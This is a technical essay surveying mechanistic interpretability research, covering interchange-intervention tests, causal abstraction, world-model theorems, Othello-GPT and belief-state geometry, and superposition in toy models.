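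Pairs with equal values of x + y are also informative. If the source is (2, 4, 9) and the base is (1, 5, 3), both sums are 6, so the swap should leave the output unchanged. This is a small example of the screening-off condition, because once the sum is fixed, the individual values of x and y should have no further effect.

### Interchange-intervention accuracy

Real networks rarely match an algorithm on every pair. The usual score is interchange-intervention accuracy, or IIA:

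IIA = (pairs on which the network and the algorithm give the same output) ÷ (pairs tested).

Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 pairs (all counts here are invented) and the network gives the output predicted for x + y in 870 of them. The IIA is then 0.87. The network's output might also match the prediction for y + z in 240 pairs, including some where both hypotheses predict the same number.

The meaning of 0.87 depends on which pairs failed. Suppose the network matched the prediction in 548 of the 550 pairs where the source's x + y was below 10, but in only 322 of the other 450. The hypothesis would then be almost exact for small sums and much less reliable for sums that need a carried digit.

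Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ran this kind of test on GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model. They had trained it to add three numbers between 1 and 10 with perfect accuracy.

Distributed alignment search tests for variables that may be spread over many units. It learns a rotation of the activations, swaps a fixed number of the rotated coordinates between source and base, and rotates the result back. It adjusts the rotation until the swaps produce the outputs the algorithm predicts.

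Pîslar and colleagues could locate x, y and z separately up to layer 4, but only the complete sum by layer 11. Between those layers, the hypothesis that the network had computed x + y fitted better than the hypotheses for the other two pairwise sums, probably because GPT-2 reads from left to right and has no access to z when it processes y. But even this hypothesis fitted only partially. The network seemed to be at different stages of the calculation for different inputs.

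The hypothesis that a single internal variable holds x + y + z had an IIA of 1 at every layer, because it doesn't specify how the network adds. Pîslar and colleagues therefore also measure a hypothesis's strength, which is the share of inputs for which it specifies some intermediate step. This trivial hypothesis has a strength of 0.

They then combined hypotheses, so that different algorithms could apply to different inputs. On a logic task with 64 possible inputs, no single hypothesis covered more than half of the inputs at an IIA of 1, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. This is a sensible way to describe a network that does not work in neat stages. However, they assigned inputs to algorithms after seeing which interventions succeeded, and a more flexible hypothesis is always easier to fit. The coverage would be stronger evidence if they had set a rule in advance for which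 inputs belonged to which algorithm.

The same framework covers many simpler patching experiments. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) shows that mediation analysis, which measures how much of an input's effect passes through a chosen component, is a special case with a chain of three variables.

### New inputs and unrestricted mappings

Every test of this kind depends on a mapping between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, if the mapping can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves the same task.

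Two of these assumptions explain why. Each layer keeps enough information to identify the input, and for any required output, each layer has some pattern of activations that produces it. In the adding network, a flexible enough mapping could recover x, y and z from the activations, compute x + z itself, and treat the result as the network's intermediate variable. After a swap, it could set the activations to whatever made the remaining layers output the right total. The network would then pass the test for x + z even if only the mapping had computed it.

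Sutter and colleagues then checked whether such mappings can be learned in practice. They repeated earlier experiments with distributed alignment search on a small network that decides whether the comparisons x₁ = x₂ and x₃ = x₄ give the same result. With rotations, they reproduced the earlier finding that the intermediate comparisons were harder to locate in the last layer. When they replaced the rotation with a small reversible neural network, IIA was close to perfect in every layer, so the earlier conclusion about where the network stored the comparisons had depended on the type of mapping.

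They also used language models from the Pythia family. The task was to complete sentences such as "Anna and Ben found a key. Ben gave it to", where the right answer is "Anna". The proposed algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded the order of the names. With non-linear mappings, IIA reached 100% in untrained models with random weights. It was also high in fully trained models that were too small to learn the task.

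These mappings had passed a test on examples outside their training data, but the names in those examples had also appeared in training. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, IIA was low. A test on new inputs is therefore useful only if they differ from the training inputs in a relevant way. For the adding network, a researcher might hold back every input in which x is 7, instead of a random tenth of all inputs.

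The most common reply is to allow only linear mappings, such as rotations, so that the mapping can't do most of the calculation itself. Some evidence supports this restriction. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, linear mappings came close to a perfect score only after full training, and their scores rose roughly as the model's own ability did. The eight-layer non-linear mapping scored nearly 100% throughout training.

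But restricting the mappings to linear ones assumes that networks store their variables linearly, and a linear test would miss the variables researchers have found that appear to be stored nonlinearly. Linear mappings also sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, so even they may learn part of the task. Sutter and colleagues found the linear assumption intuitively attractive but could not justify it formally. They recommend linear mappings when there is reason to expect linear storage, and otherwise some trade-off between the mapping's complexity and its accuracy. Researchers who use probes have faced the same trade-off for years without settling it.

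### Networks that should fail

A result that holds in a second network is less likely to be an accident of one training run. Testing the theory on networks in which it should fail is just as important.

In a 2021 study, Geiger and colleagues compared a network that did well on a task with one that did poorly. The networks had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, using sentences with several words such as "every", "no" and "not". A model based on BERT, an early transformer, was right 88% of the time and partly matched an algorithm that compared the sentences phrase by phrase. A simpler network was right only 46% of the time and showed no such structure. If both had matched the algorithm equally well, the match could not have explained why the BERT-based model did better.

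Untrained networks provide a stricter comparison. Their weights are random, so any learned mechanism that a method finds in them must be spurious. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to randomised Pythia models of many sizes. They measured how accurately the autoencoder reconstructs the activations, and they computed an automatic interpretability score. Both are common measures of quality. For the interpretability score, a language model describes what activates each dictionary entry, and a further check measures how well the description works.

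In many settings, the scores for random and trained networks were similar. One likely reason is that random weights still pass on differences between tokens, so an entry can respond reliably to a particular word even though the network has learned nothing about it. An entry with a clear label may therefore not be part of any learned computation.

This means that a high average score is not enough, though entries found in trained networks may still be meaningful. How well sparse autoencoders perform on practical tasks is a separate question. Heap and colleagues recommend routine comparisons with randomised networks and measures of how abstract a feature is. Both seem reasonable, and comparison with a random network is also useful for causal tests, given the results of Sutter and colleagues.

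### Several explanations can pass

A method that fails to explain random networks may still accept several incompatible explanations of a trained one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for this problem in networks small enough for them to list every candidate explanation.

Their main example computes XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logical operations. One is "A or B, but not both". Another is "A without B, or B without A". The network had two hidden layers of three units each, and Méloux and colleagues examined it in two ways:

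- **Starting with the circuit.** They tried every part of the network as a separate circuit and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. On average, there were about 536 ways to interpret the units of each circuit as logical operations.
- **Starting with the algorithm.** They took two ways of computing XOR and looked for places in the network that matched the intermediate steps. They found 159 mappings with a perfect IIA, and both algorithms had some.

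Altogether, about 45,700 explanations passed, and most were incompatible with one another. The number of explanations increased with the size of the network. When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit method and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm method. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had at least 3,209 valid circuits in its final layers alone.

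Another encouraging result was that networks computing several logical operations at once had fewer valid explanations, at least up to four operations. A language model uses the same weights for a great many tasks, which might similarly reduce the number of valid explanations. But nobody has shown this for a large model, and Méloux and colleagues reasonably put the burden of proof on those who expect the problem to disappear.

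Two apparently valid explanations of the same model can contradict each other, even outside deliberately constructed examples. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes a case in which two research teams studied the same algorithmic task and proposed contradictory mechanisms for the same model.

Several accounts of a network may work equally well. How much this matters depends on the purpose of the explanation, and someone who wants to predict or control the network may not mind. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that assume different basic quantities but make identical predictions. Méloux and colleagues mention a dispute about swapping activations. Critics said that swapping could switch on pathways the network does not normally use, so that the resulting explanation misdescribed it. Part of the reply was that the explanation still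 let researchers predict and manipulate the network.

That reply does not satisfy those who want to know what the network actually does. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness from explanatory faithfulness. An explanation has the first if it gives the same outputs as the network, and the second if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations layer by layer. They argue that a network has a single ideal explanation in terms of its learned structure. Such an explanation could exist even if current tests cannot identify it. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests that would account for all of the network's internal states, including those an explanation leaves out.

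A mid-level theory has to predict the effects of interventions, so the practical way to test rival theories is to look for an intervention for which they predict different effects. If there isn't one, the choice between them matters little for prediction.

### New predictions and cheaper descriptions

When several explanations fit the existing results, researchers need other grounds for choosing among them. Benchmarks have covered particular methods or artificial tasks, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi found no common standard for comparing explanations across methods. In *Evaluating Explanations*, they propose such a standard, the Explanatory Virtues Framework, based on the philosophy of science.

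An explanation must first be valid, which in their terms means that it:

- concerns the network itself, not the wider system around it;
- refers to real things inside the network;
- traces a chain of causes;
- makes predictions that could turn out to be false.

They then compare valid explanations by their virtues, meaning properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They think three virtues are especially important for choosing between explanations.

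**Fruitfulness** is success on data that was not available when the researcher framed the explanation. Ideally, the researcher looks for cases that might prove the explanation wrong. For the adding network, the x + y hypothesis predicts that adding noise at the proposed place will cause errors that depend on the sum of x and y but not on which two numbers produced it. If nobody has tried this, a correct prediction is better evidence than another successful swap.

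**Simplicity** can mean the number of things an explanation assumes, the length of its description, or the length of the shortest program that would generate it. These measures can rank explanations differently, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard which one to use as an open question. Simplicity also did not single out one explanation in the experiments by Méloux and colleagues.

**Being hard to vary** means that no small change would improve the explanation once its added complexity counts against it. The score is

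log(accuracy) − complexity,

where accuracy is the probability that the explanation gives to the observed results. Suppose, with invented figures in bits, that the x + y hypothesis has a log-accuracy of −100 and a complexity of 40, which makes its score −140. An exception for sums above 9 adds 20 bits of complexity. If the exception raises log-accuracy only to −95, the score falls to −155 and the exception isn't worthwhile. If it raises log-accuracy to −60, the score rises to −120 and the original hypothesis was too easy to improve.

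The framework also favours explanations that cover many observations with the same parts and appeal to general laws. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate circuit research well on causes and testability but poorly on unification, because researchers usually explain one circuit at a time and have few principles for predicting which circuits a network will contain. They criticise sparse autoencoders for being easy to adjust, because researchers can enlarge the dictionary without a clear reason and some entries have little effect on the network's output.

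These ratings are the judgement of two researchers, and the virtues can conflict, since a more accurate explanation is often less simple. The framework is more useful as a checklist for evaluating explanations than as a way to calculate which one is best.

Compact proofs turn part of the comparison into a calculation. Researchers use an explanation to write a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy for the network. They judge the explanation by how high the guarantee is and how much computation it takes to prove. For the adding network, the obvious proof is to run all 1,000 inputs, which gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding. An explanation is useful here if it gives nearly as high a guarantee with much less computation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that faithful explanations lead to better guarantees and shorter proofs in the networks tried so far, but nobody yet knows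 how to get informative guarantees for much larger models.

For a large language model, researchers can still make a rougher comparison between a theory of its internals and accounts that ignore them. For instance, researchers can predict from the training objective that GPT-4 counts 30 letters more reliably than 29. A theory of GPT-4's internals that predicted only this would add nothing to that prediction, however well it scored on interchange interventions.

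## Do trained networks contain models of their world?

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) concluded from a theorem that a successful regulator has to model whatever it regulates, and that the brain must therefore model its environment. If this held for trained networks, researchers would know before examining a network that they should look for a model of its environment.

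"World model" has since become a loose term. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), researchers use it for learned simulators, video generators and several kinds of predictive model. It helps to separate three things that a network might contain:

- the present state of its surroundings, such as the position of the pieces in a game;
- the rules by which that state changes;
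- a belief, meaning a probability for each possible state when the real one is hidden.

### The good regulator theorem

Let S be the state of the system, R the regulator's action and Z the outcome that they jointly produce. Conant and Ashby count regulation as successful when the outcomes vary as little as possible. They measure the variation by entropy,

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z),

which is zero when the outcome is always the same. The theorem states that the simplest regulator with the lowest possible entropy chooses its action as a function of the state, so that R = h(S).

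The proof has two steps:

1. In any one state, every action that an optimal regulator might take leads to the same outcome. Suppose instead that the regulator sometimes produced 15° and sometimes 20° in the same weather, and that over all weathers these outcomes had probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The entropy would be 0.97 bits. If the regulator chose 15° a little more often, so that the probabilities became 0.7 and 0.3, the entropy would fall to 0.88 bits. The original regulator was therefore not optimal.
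2. If several actions remain for a state, they all produce the same outcome, so we can keep one and discard the rest. This leaves exactly one action for each state, which is the function h.

A greenhouse shows how little this requires:

| Weather | Vent closed | Half open | Open | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frost | 15° | 10° | 5° | Closed |
| Mild | 20° | 15° | 10° | Half open |
| Hot | 25° | 20° | 15° | Open |
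| Windy | 20° | 15° | 15° | Half open or open |

The best policy keeps the greenhouse at 15° in all weather. A gardener who tosses a coin on windy days to choose between the two good settings does equally well. Conant and Ashby accept that such regulators are not models in their sense, and call them unnecessarily complex. A gardener who always uses the half-open setting in wind does have a "model", but it is only the last column, which gives one setting for each kind of weather. It contains no temperatures and nothing about how today's weather affects tomorrow's.

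Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that h could even be a constant, in which case the model would carry no information about the world. If better insulation held the greenhouse at 15° in any weather with the vent closed, the gardener could nail the vent shut, and it would still count as a model of the weather. Wentworth (2021) notes in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that the proof also lets the regulator observe the state directly, so it never has to infer the state. The original theorem also assumes that the state and the action together determine the outcome, although *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* removes that assumption.

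Like the law of requisite variety, then, the theorem is about a table of outcomes. It does not reach the inside of the regulator.

### When a regulator needs a memory

Wentworth first repairs the theorem by giving the regulator some data X instead of the state itself. The simplest optimal regulator then behaves as if it calculated the probability of each state given X and chose its action from those probabilities alone, though it may not actually make this calculation.

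The second repair does apply to the regulator's internals. The regulator receives information in two rounds, X and then Y, and has to store some information, M, from the first round until it has seen the second.

Suppose a factory's morning engineer reads the gauges on a boiler and leaves a note for the afternoon engineer, who learns the price of a repair and decides whether to pay it. A breakdown would cost £100, so the repair is worthwhile if it costs less than £100 times the probability of a breakdown. If repairs always cost £50, the note only needs to contain "repair" or "don't repair". If the price could be anything up to £100, the note has to give the probability itself, because even probabilities of 0.60 and 0.61 lead to different decisions when the price is £60.50. The shortest note that is enough for any price contains the probability and no other information from the gauges.

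Wentworth proves the general version. M must be equivalent to the full set of probabilities P(S | X), although the regulator may encode them in any way, under four conditions:

- the regulator's decisions are optimal;
- information arrives in at least two rounds;
- the regulator stores as little as it can;
- the second round can pose enough different problems to make every difference in probability matter.

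This is a claim about internals, but trained networks meet its conditions only loosely. They are never exactly optimal, and a transformer can look back at all the preceding text at every step, so it doesn't have to compress the past into one short summary.

### Agents that can pursue many goals

Richens and colleagues take a different route, through competence at many tasks. They define a world model as an estimate of the transition probabilities, meaning the chance P that action a in state s leads to state s′. Their theorem makes these assumptions about the environment and the agent:

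- the environment has finitely many states, its probabilities don't change over time, and every state is reachable from every other;
- the agent observes the state fully, has at least two actions and does not act at random;
- the agent can pursue goals made of up to n steps in sequence, including goals of the form "do this or that";
- for each such goal, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent.

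Anyone who can set the agent goals and watch its actions can then recover every transition probability, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

To see how the recovery works, imagine a robot and a jammed door that opens on 30% of attempts. We offer the robot two goals for its next ten attempts. The first is that the door opens at most r times, and the second is that it opens more than r times. The robot's first move commits it to one of them. When r is 2, the second goal is more likely to succeed (62% against 38%). When r is 3, the first is more likely (65% against 35%). A robot that chooses well therefore switches from the second goal to the first when r reaches 3, and from that switch we can infer that the door opens about three times in ten.

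With δ = 0.1, the theorem guarantees the following:

| True probability | Error at depth 11 | Depth 101 | Depth 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.005 |

At depth 101, the possible error in the rare event's estimated probability is larger than the probability itself, so an agent can be quite capable and still have no usable estimate of how likely rare events are. An agent that only has to achieve immediate results needs no world model, and Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover anything about the transition probabilities from its choices.

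They also tested the method on agents that violated its assumptions. They trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and every agent failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee no longer usefully limited the error. The average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the length of the goals the agents had learned to handle.

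*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and do not see the full state. The extension requires δ to be below one half, because otherwise an agent could meet the standard by tossing a coin to choose between the two goals, which would reveal nothing. For agents that do not act at random, Cifuentes also shows that far fewer goals are enough and that the error shrinks faster, in proportion to log n / n.

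Cifuentes discusses an odd consequence of the extension. Even if all states look identical to the agent, the theorem implies that a nearly optimal agent has a world model, because the goals refer to the hidden states. To earn its high score, the agent must choose the more likely goal at the start. After that it can move at random, and it may achieve the goal without any sign that it has done so. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, it could be optimal without a world model. A time penalty might also make the result false, because moving at random would no longer be the best policy.

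These theorems are much stronger than Conant and Ashby's, since the recovered model predicts how the environment will change. But they establish only that the information exists in the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues state that they have not shown how the agent uses it, for planning or anything else. Their method never looks at activations, so it applies to any agent, but it is also a new version of Ashby's black-box experiment. We could not use it to find out where in a network the 30% is stored, or whether changing some activation would turn it into 60%.

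### A network trained on Othello moves

The best-known case in which researchers looked inside a network for a model of its world is a small transformer trained on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and all trapped discs change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colours of the discs already on the board.

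Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an 8-layer network, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves such as "E3, D3, C4". The training data contained no board and no rules. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorisation, they trained another copy without the games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate on games it had never seen was 0.02%.

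They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes had error rates of at least 20%. Small non-linear probes had error rates as low as 1.7%, compared with about 26% on an untrained network.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found why the linear probes had failed. The network encodes each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. These labels swap at every turn, so a probe must combine them with whose turn it is to recover the colors, which a weighted sum cannot do. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes were right 99.6% of the time at the best layer.

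The discovery also made interventions simpler. Li and colleagues had edited the board by repeatedly adjusting activations until their probe reported a different disc. Nanda and colleagues just added the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the activations, then compared the network's top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. Across 1,000 cases, they counted the average number of wrong or missing moves:

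| Intervention | Change a disc's colour | Erase a disc |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.72 | 2.73 |
| Non-linear editing | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Adding one direction | 0.10 | 0.02 |

This is strong evidence by the standards set out for testing a network's internals. Probes can read the board from the network, including in new games. Editing the board representation changes the output as predicted, even when the edit creates a position that no legal game could reach. Probes fail on the untrained network, as expected. A version trained on championship games made illegal moves 5.17% of the time, and its board was also harder to read, with a probe error of 9.4% at best. Because the successful edit only adds a fixed direction, the mapping can do little of the computation credited to the network.

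A probe's success alone would have been weaker evidence. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe succeeds even on a one-layer version of the network.

Still, the internal board does not fully explain how the network predicts legal moves. If the network always computed the board before the legal moves, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30, halfway through the game, the correct moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board, and that this became more common towards the end. Most of the remaining empty squares are legal moves late in a game, so a simpler rule may be enough to predict them. Editing the internal board still worked in late positions, with an average of 0.11 errors. Nanda and colleagues therefore suggest that several circuits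 operate in parallel.

None of the theorems strictly predicted this result. Othello-GPT has one task and pursues no goals, so the theorem of Richens and colleagues does not cover it. Wentworth's theorem comes closer to applying, because different boards allow different moves later on, but the network can reread the entire list of moves at each step, so it doesn't need to store the board. The experiment adds a set of 64 variables, each with three values, that predicts the effects of interventions on a network that handles 512 numbers per move in every layer. This is close to a mid-level theory for this one game.

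### Beliefs about hidden states

In Othello, the moves determine the board exactly. More often, the data only make some hidden states more likely than others, so a good predictor has to track their probabilities. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) used a theory called computational mechanics to predict what a network should represent in such cases. The residual stream is the list of numbers that every layer of a transformer adds to.

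Their training data came from hidden Markov models. These are processes that move between hidden states at random and emit a token at each move. One simple example produces a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats. It has three hidden states:

- Z, from which the next token is always 0;
- O, from which it is always 1;
- R, from which it is 0 or 1 with equal probability.

An observer who knows this process but not where it started should assign a probability of 1/3 to each state. Suppose the first token is 1. It cannot have come from Z. The joint probability that it came from O is 1/3, and from R it is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. Dividing each by their total, 1/2, gives 2/3 for O and 1/3 for R. The process then moves from O to R or from R to Z, so the new belief is 2/3 for R and 1/3 for Z. If the second token is also 1, only R can have produced it, so the observer knows that the process is now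 in Z and that a 0 comes next.

The general rule is η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾𝟏). The old belief η is a row of probabilities, and T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table of the probabilities of emitting token x while moving from each state to each other state. Multiplying by 𝟏, a column of ones, sums the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾, and dividing by that sum makes the probabilities in the new belief η′ total 1.

A belief about three states can be drawn as a point in a triangle, with certainty about one state at each corner. The process above produces only a few points, but another process, Mess3, produces an intricate fractal, which makes it a demanding test. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on Mess3 and looked for a flat, two-dimensional slice of its 64-dimensional activations that matched the beliefs. They found the fractal, and it became sharper as training went on. A fit based on 20% of the data also worked for the other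 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the pattern collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the method does not find a fractal in just any data.

One possible objection is that the activations encode only next-token probabilities. A network that did this would fail to distinguish two situations in the simple process. The digits 0 and 1 are equally likely to come next both at the outset and after the sequence 01, when the process is certain to be in R. But after 01 the token after next must be a 0, whereas at the outset it could be either.

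Shai and colleagues tested the objection with a process that emits two random digits followed by a third that is 1 if exactly one of them was 1. An observer of this process can hold 36 distinct beliefs about its hidden state, many of which give the same next-token probabilities. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) and matched distances between next-token probabilities much less well (R² = 0.31). In this case the beliefs could be read only from all the layers together, not from any single layer.

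Of the results here, this one has the best claim to have been predicted by theory. James Crutchfield and Cosma Shalizi, the critic of cybernetics, proved a result in computational mechanics about what an ideal predictor must remember. It implies that a recurrent network, which has to carry its memory from step to step, can predict as well as possible only if it retains all the information about the past that helps predict the future. Crutchfield's *Requisite Complexity* presents this line of work as a modern view of Conant and Ashby's theorem, and present-day complex-systems research as a revival and extension of Wiener's cybernetics.

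Shai and colleagues say that the theory's implication for transformers is much less obvious, and they mention a hand-built transformer that solves the three-digit task perfectly without storing beliefs linearly. The theory therefore explains why the information should be present, but not why training leads the network to store it linearly. The experiment also includes only the first kind of test, so it does not show whether the network uses these representations to update its beliefs. The processes had only three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. For natural language, Shai and colleagues expect the beliefs to have more dimensions than the network, so the network would have to compress them.

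### Beliefs in larger language models

Two years later, *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reported the same geometry in Qwen3.5-9B, a language model that had not been trained for the purpose. The prompts contained only tokens from a hidden Markov model. Linear probes recovered the beliefs from Qwen's activations on held-out tokens, and did better than controls with random or shuffled beliefs. For every process except Mess3, the activations contained more information about the beliefs than the true next-token probabilities did.

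However, a probe fitted to one version of a process worked well on a version with similar probabilities but badly on a dissimilar one. The probes have therefore not isolated a general variable for "belief about the hidden state", if the model has one. These results also pass only the first kind of test.

The earlier experiments also used strings of artificial tokens, which are very different from ordinary text. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) raises this objection and proposes hiding a variable with eight values in text that reads naturally. It also warns against confusing the geometry of beliefs with the geometry of concepts. Beliefs about the day of the week would be points that represent probabilities, such as 70% Monday and 30% Tuesday. The concepts of Monday and Tuesday have their own arrangement, and one geometry need not follow from the other.

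Interpretation is also harder when researchers don't know the hidden states in advance. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looks for triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents among the dictionary entries that sparse autoencoders extract from pretrained models. Entries can form a triangle without representing a mixture of probabilities, just because each is active in a different region of a shared variable. One sign of this "tiling artifact" is that the best single entry predicts the outcome as well as the position in the triangle does.

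### Good predictions without a coherent map

The most important opposing evidence comes from *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), in which Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The networks almost always proposed legal turns, which looks like knowledge of the street map.

Vafa and colleagues then applied a stricter test. Two partial journeys that have reached the same junction and have the same destination should allow exactly the same continuations. If they have reached different junctions, some continuation should be possible from only one of them. The networks often failed this test. When the researchers reconstructed the map implied by the networks' directions, it contained streets that could not physically exist. Forced detours also made the networks much worse at reaching their destinations.

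The test is a behavioural version of screening off, since the route taken so far should not matter once the current junction and the destination are fixed. Vafa and colleagues also applied it to networks trained on Othello games. A network trained on random games did well and one trained on championship games did not, which agrees with the difference Li and colleagues found with their probes.

The taxi networks are consistent with the theorem about general agents, which covers agents that do well at a very wide range of goals. These networks did well mainly on the kinds of route they had seen, and they had trouble with detours, as one would expect of a system without an accurate transition model. But the results undermine the common inference that a network with near-perfect next-token predictions has a coherent picture of whatever produced the tokens. A network can have a street wrong with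 almost no increase in its training loss if few journeys depend on that street.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted the planets' future positions well. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on a planet and searched for a formula that fit its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. The resulting formulas looked nothing like Newton's law and varied with the sample of solar systems used.

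The activations may still contain information about force that the extra training failed to draw out, but the test does show that the network could not readily reuse force as a variable. An astronomer can predict where a planet will be from the shape of its orbit without knowing the law of gravity, so training a network only to predict positions does little to make it store anything more general.

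## Does superposition explain how networks store concepts?

Othello-GPT has 512 numbers per move to represent 64 squares, so it has plenty of room. But a language model must represent more than fifty thousand tokens, and many more abstract concepts, with at most a few thousand numbers, as Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) point out in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*.

The superposition hypothesis holds that the concepts fit because their directions overlap slightly. It is a serious candidate for a mid-level theory, since it has a mathematical model and a short list of assumptions:

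- a network represents each feature as a direction and adds together the directions of the features present (the linear representation hypothesis);
- most features are sparse, meaning that they are absent from most inputs;
- there are more useful features than dimensions;
- some features matter more than others for the task.

### A network small enough to understand

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested the idea in a network that squeezes n feature values, x, into a smaller set of m numbers, h, and then tries to recover them:

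h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction for one feature. The network reads a feature back by taking the dot product of h with that feature's direction, adding a constant from b, and applying ReLU, which replaces negative results with zero. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′, weighted by each feature's importance. Each feature is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.

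The smallest case has two features and one dimension. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this case for features that are each present with probability p and otherwise absent. The network could store one feature and ignore the other, which gives an expected squared error of p. Or it could store the first as +1 and the second as −1. ReLU then recovers both perfectly unless they occur together, when they cancel out and the network misses both, so the expected squared error is 2p².

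If each feature is present 5% of the time, ignoring one feature gives an error of 0.05, while having both share the dimension gives an error of 0.005. Sharing is better whenever each feature is present less than half the time. The advantage also depends on ReLU, because a purely linear readout can never account for more than half of the variation in either feature, however rare the features are.

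### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues trained the network on five features with only two dimensions available. The result depended on the sparsity:

| Sparsity | What the network stored |
|---|---|
| 0% | The two most important features, at right angles |
| 80% | The four most important features, in two opposite pairs |
| 90% | All five features, in a pentagon |

Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72° apart, so directions of length 1 overlap by cos 72°, or about 0.31. The other pairs are 144° apart and overlap by −0.81. If we call the features A to E in order around the pentagon, the readings before the constant and ReLU are:

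| Features present | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| A and B | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| A and C | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

When only A is present, ReLU removes the negative readings, and a small negative constant can remove the two readings of 0.31. The constant also lowers the reading for A, so the trained network makes its directions slightly longer. But when A and C are both present, B has the highest reading even though it is absent, and no constant can correct that.

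The pentagon is therefore a good arrangement only if features rarely occur together. If each is present 5% of the time, two or more are present in about 2% of inputs, compared with 81% if each is present half the time.

The toy model also has sharp transitions. In a version with five equally important features, Elhage and colleagues made one feature progressively rarer. The pentagon stretched at first. When that feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the pentagon collapsed into two opposite pairs, and the network no longer represented the rare feature. They confirmed that this is the point where the two pairs start to have a lower loss than the pentagon.

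*Toy Models of Superposition* cautions that the geometry seems almost too elegant, that there is a good chance it is partly peculiar to the toy model, and that it is very unclear what would carry over to real networks.

### Thousands of dimensions

Overlaps are much smaller in a large network. Two random directions of length 1 in m dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√m. For m = 4,096, that is 1/64, or about 0.016, an angle of roughly 89°. If k other features are present at strength 1, their combined interference with any one reading is typically about √(k/m). That is 0.11 for 50 features and 0.49 for 1,000, so interference stays small only when few features are present at once.

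The number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit into a space grows exponentially with its dimension. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) concludes that, with enough sparsity, one layer can store exponentially many features in a form that later layers can easily read. According to Shi and colleagues, the layer's width has to grow roughly as k² log d for a single linear readout to recover any combination of k features out of d. A layer can therefore store an enormous number of features only if relatively few are present at once.

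Computing with features takes more room than storing them. For one family of logical tasks, Shi and colleagues report a limit on how many outputs a network of fixed depth can compute. The limit grows slightly more slowly than the square of the network's width.

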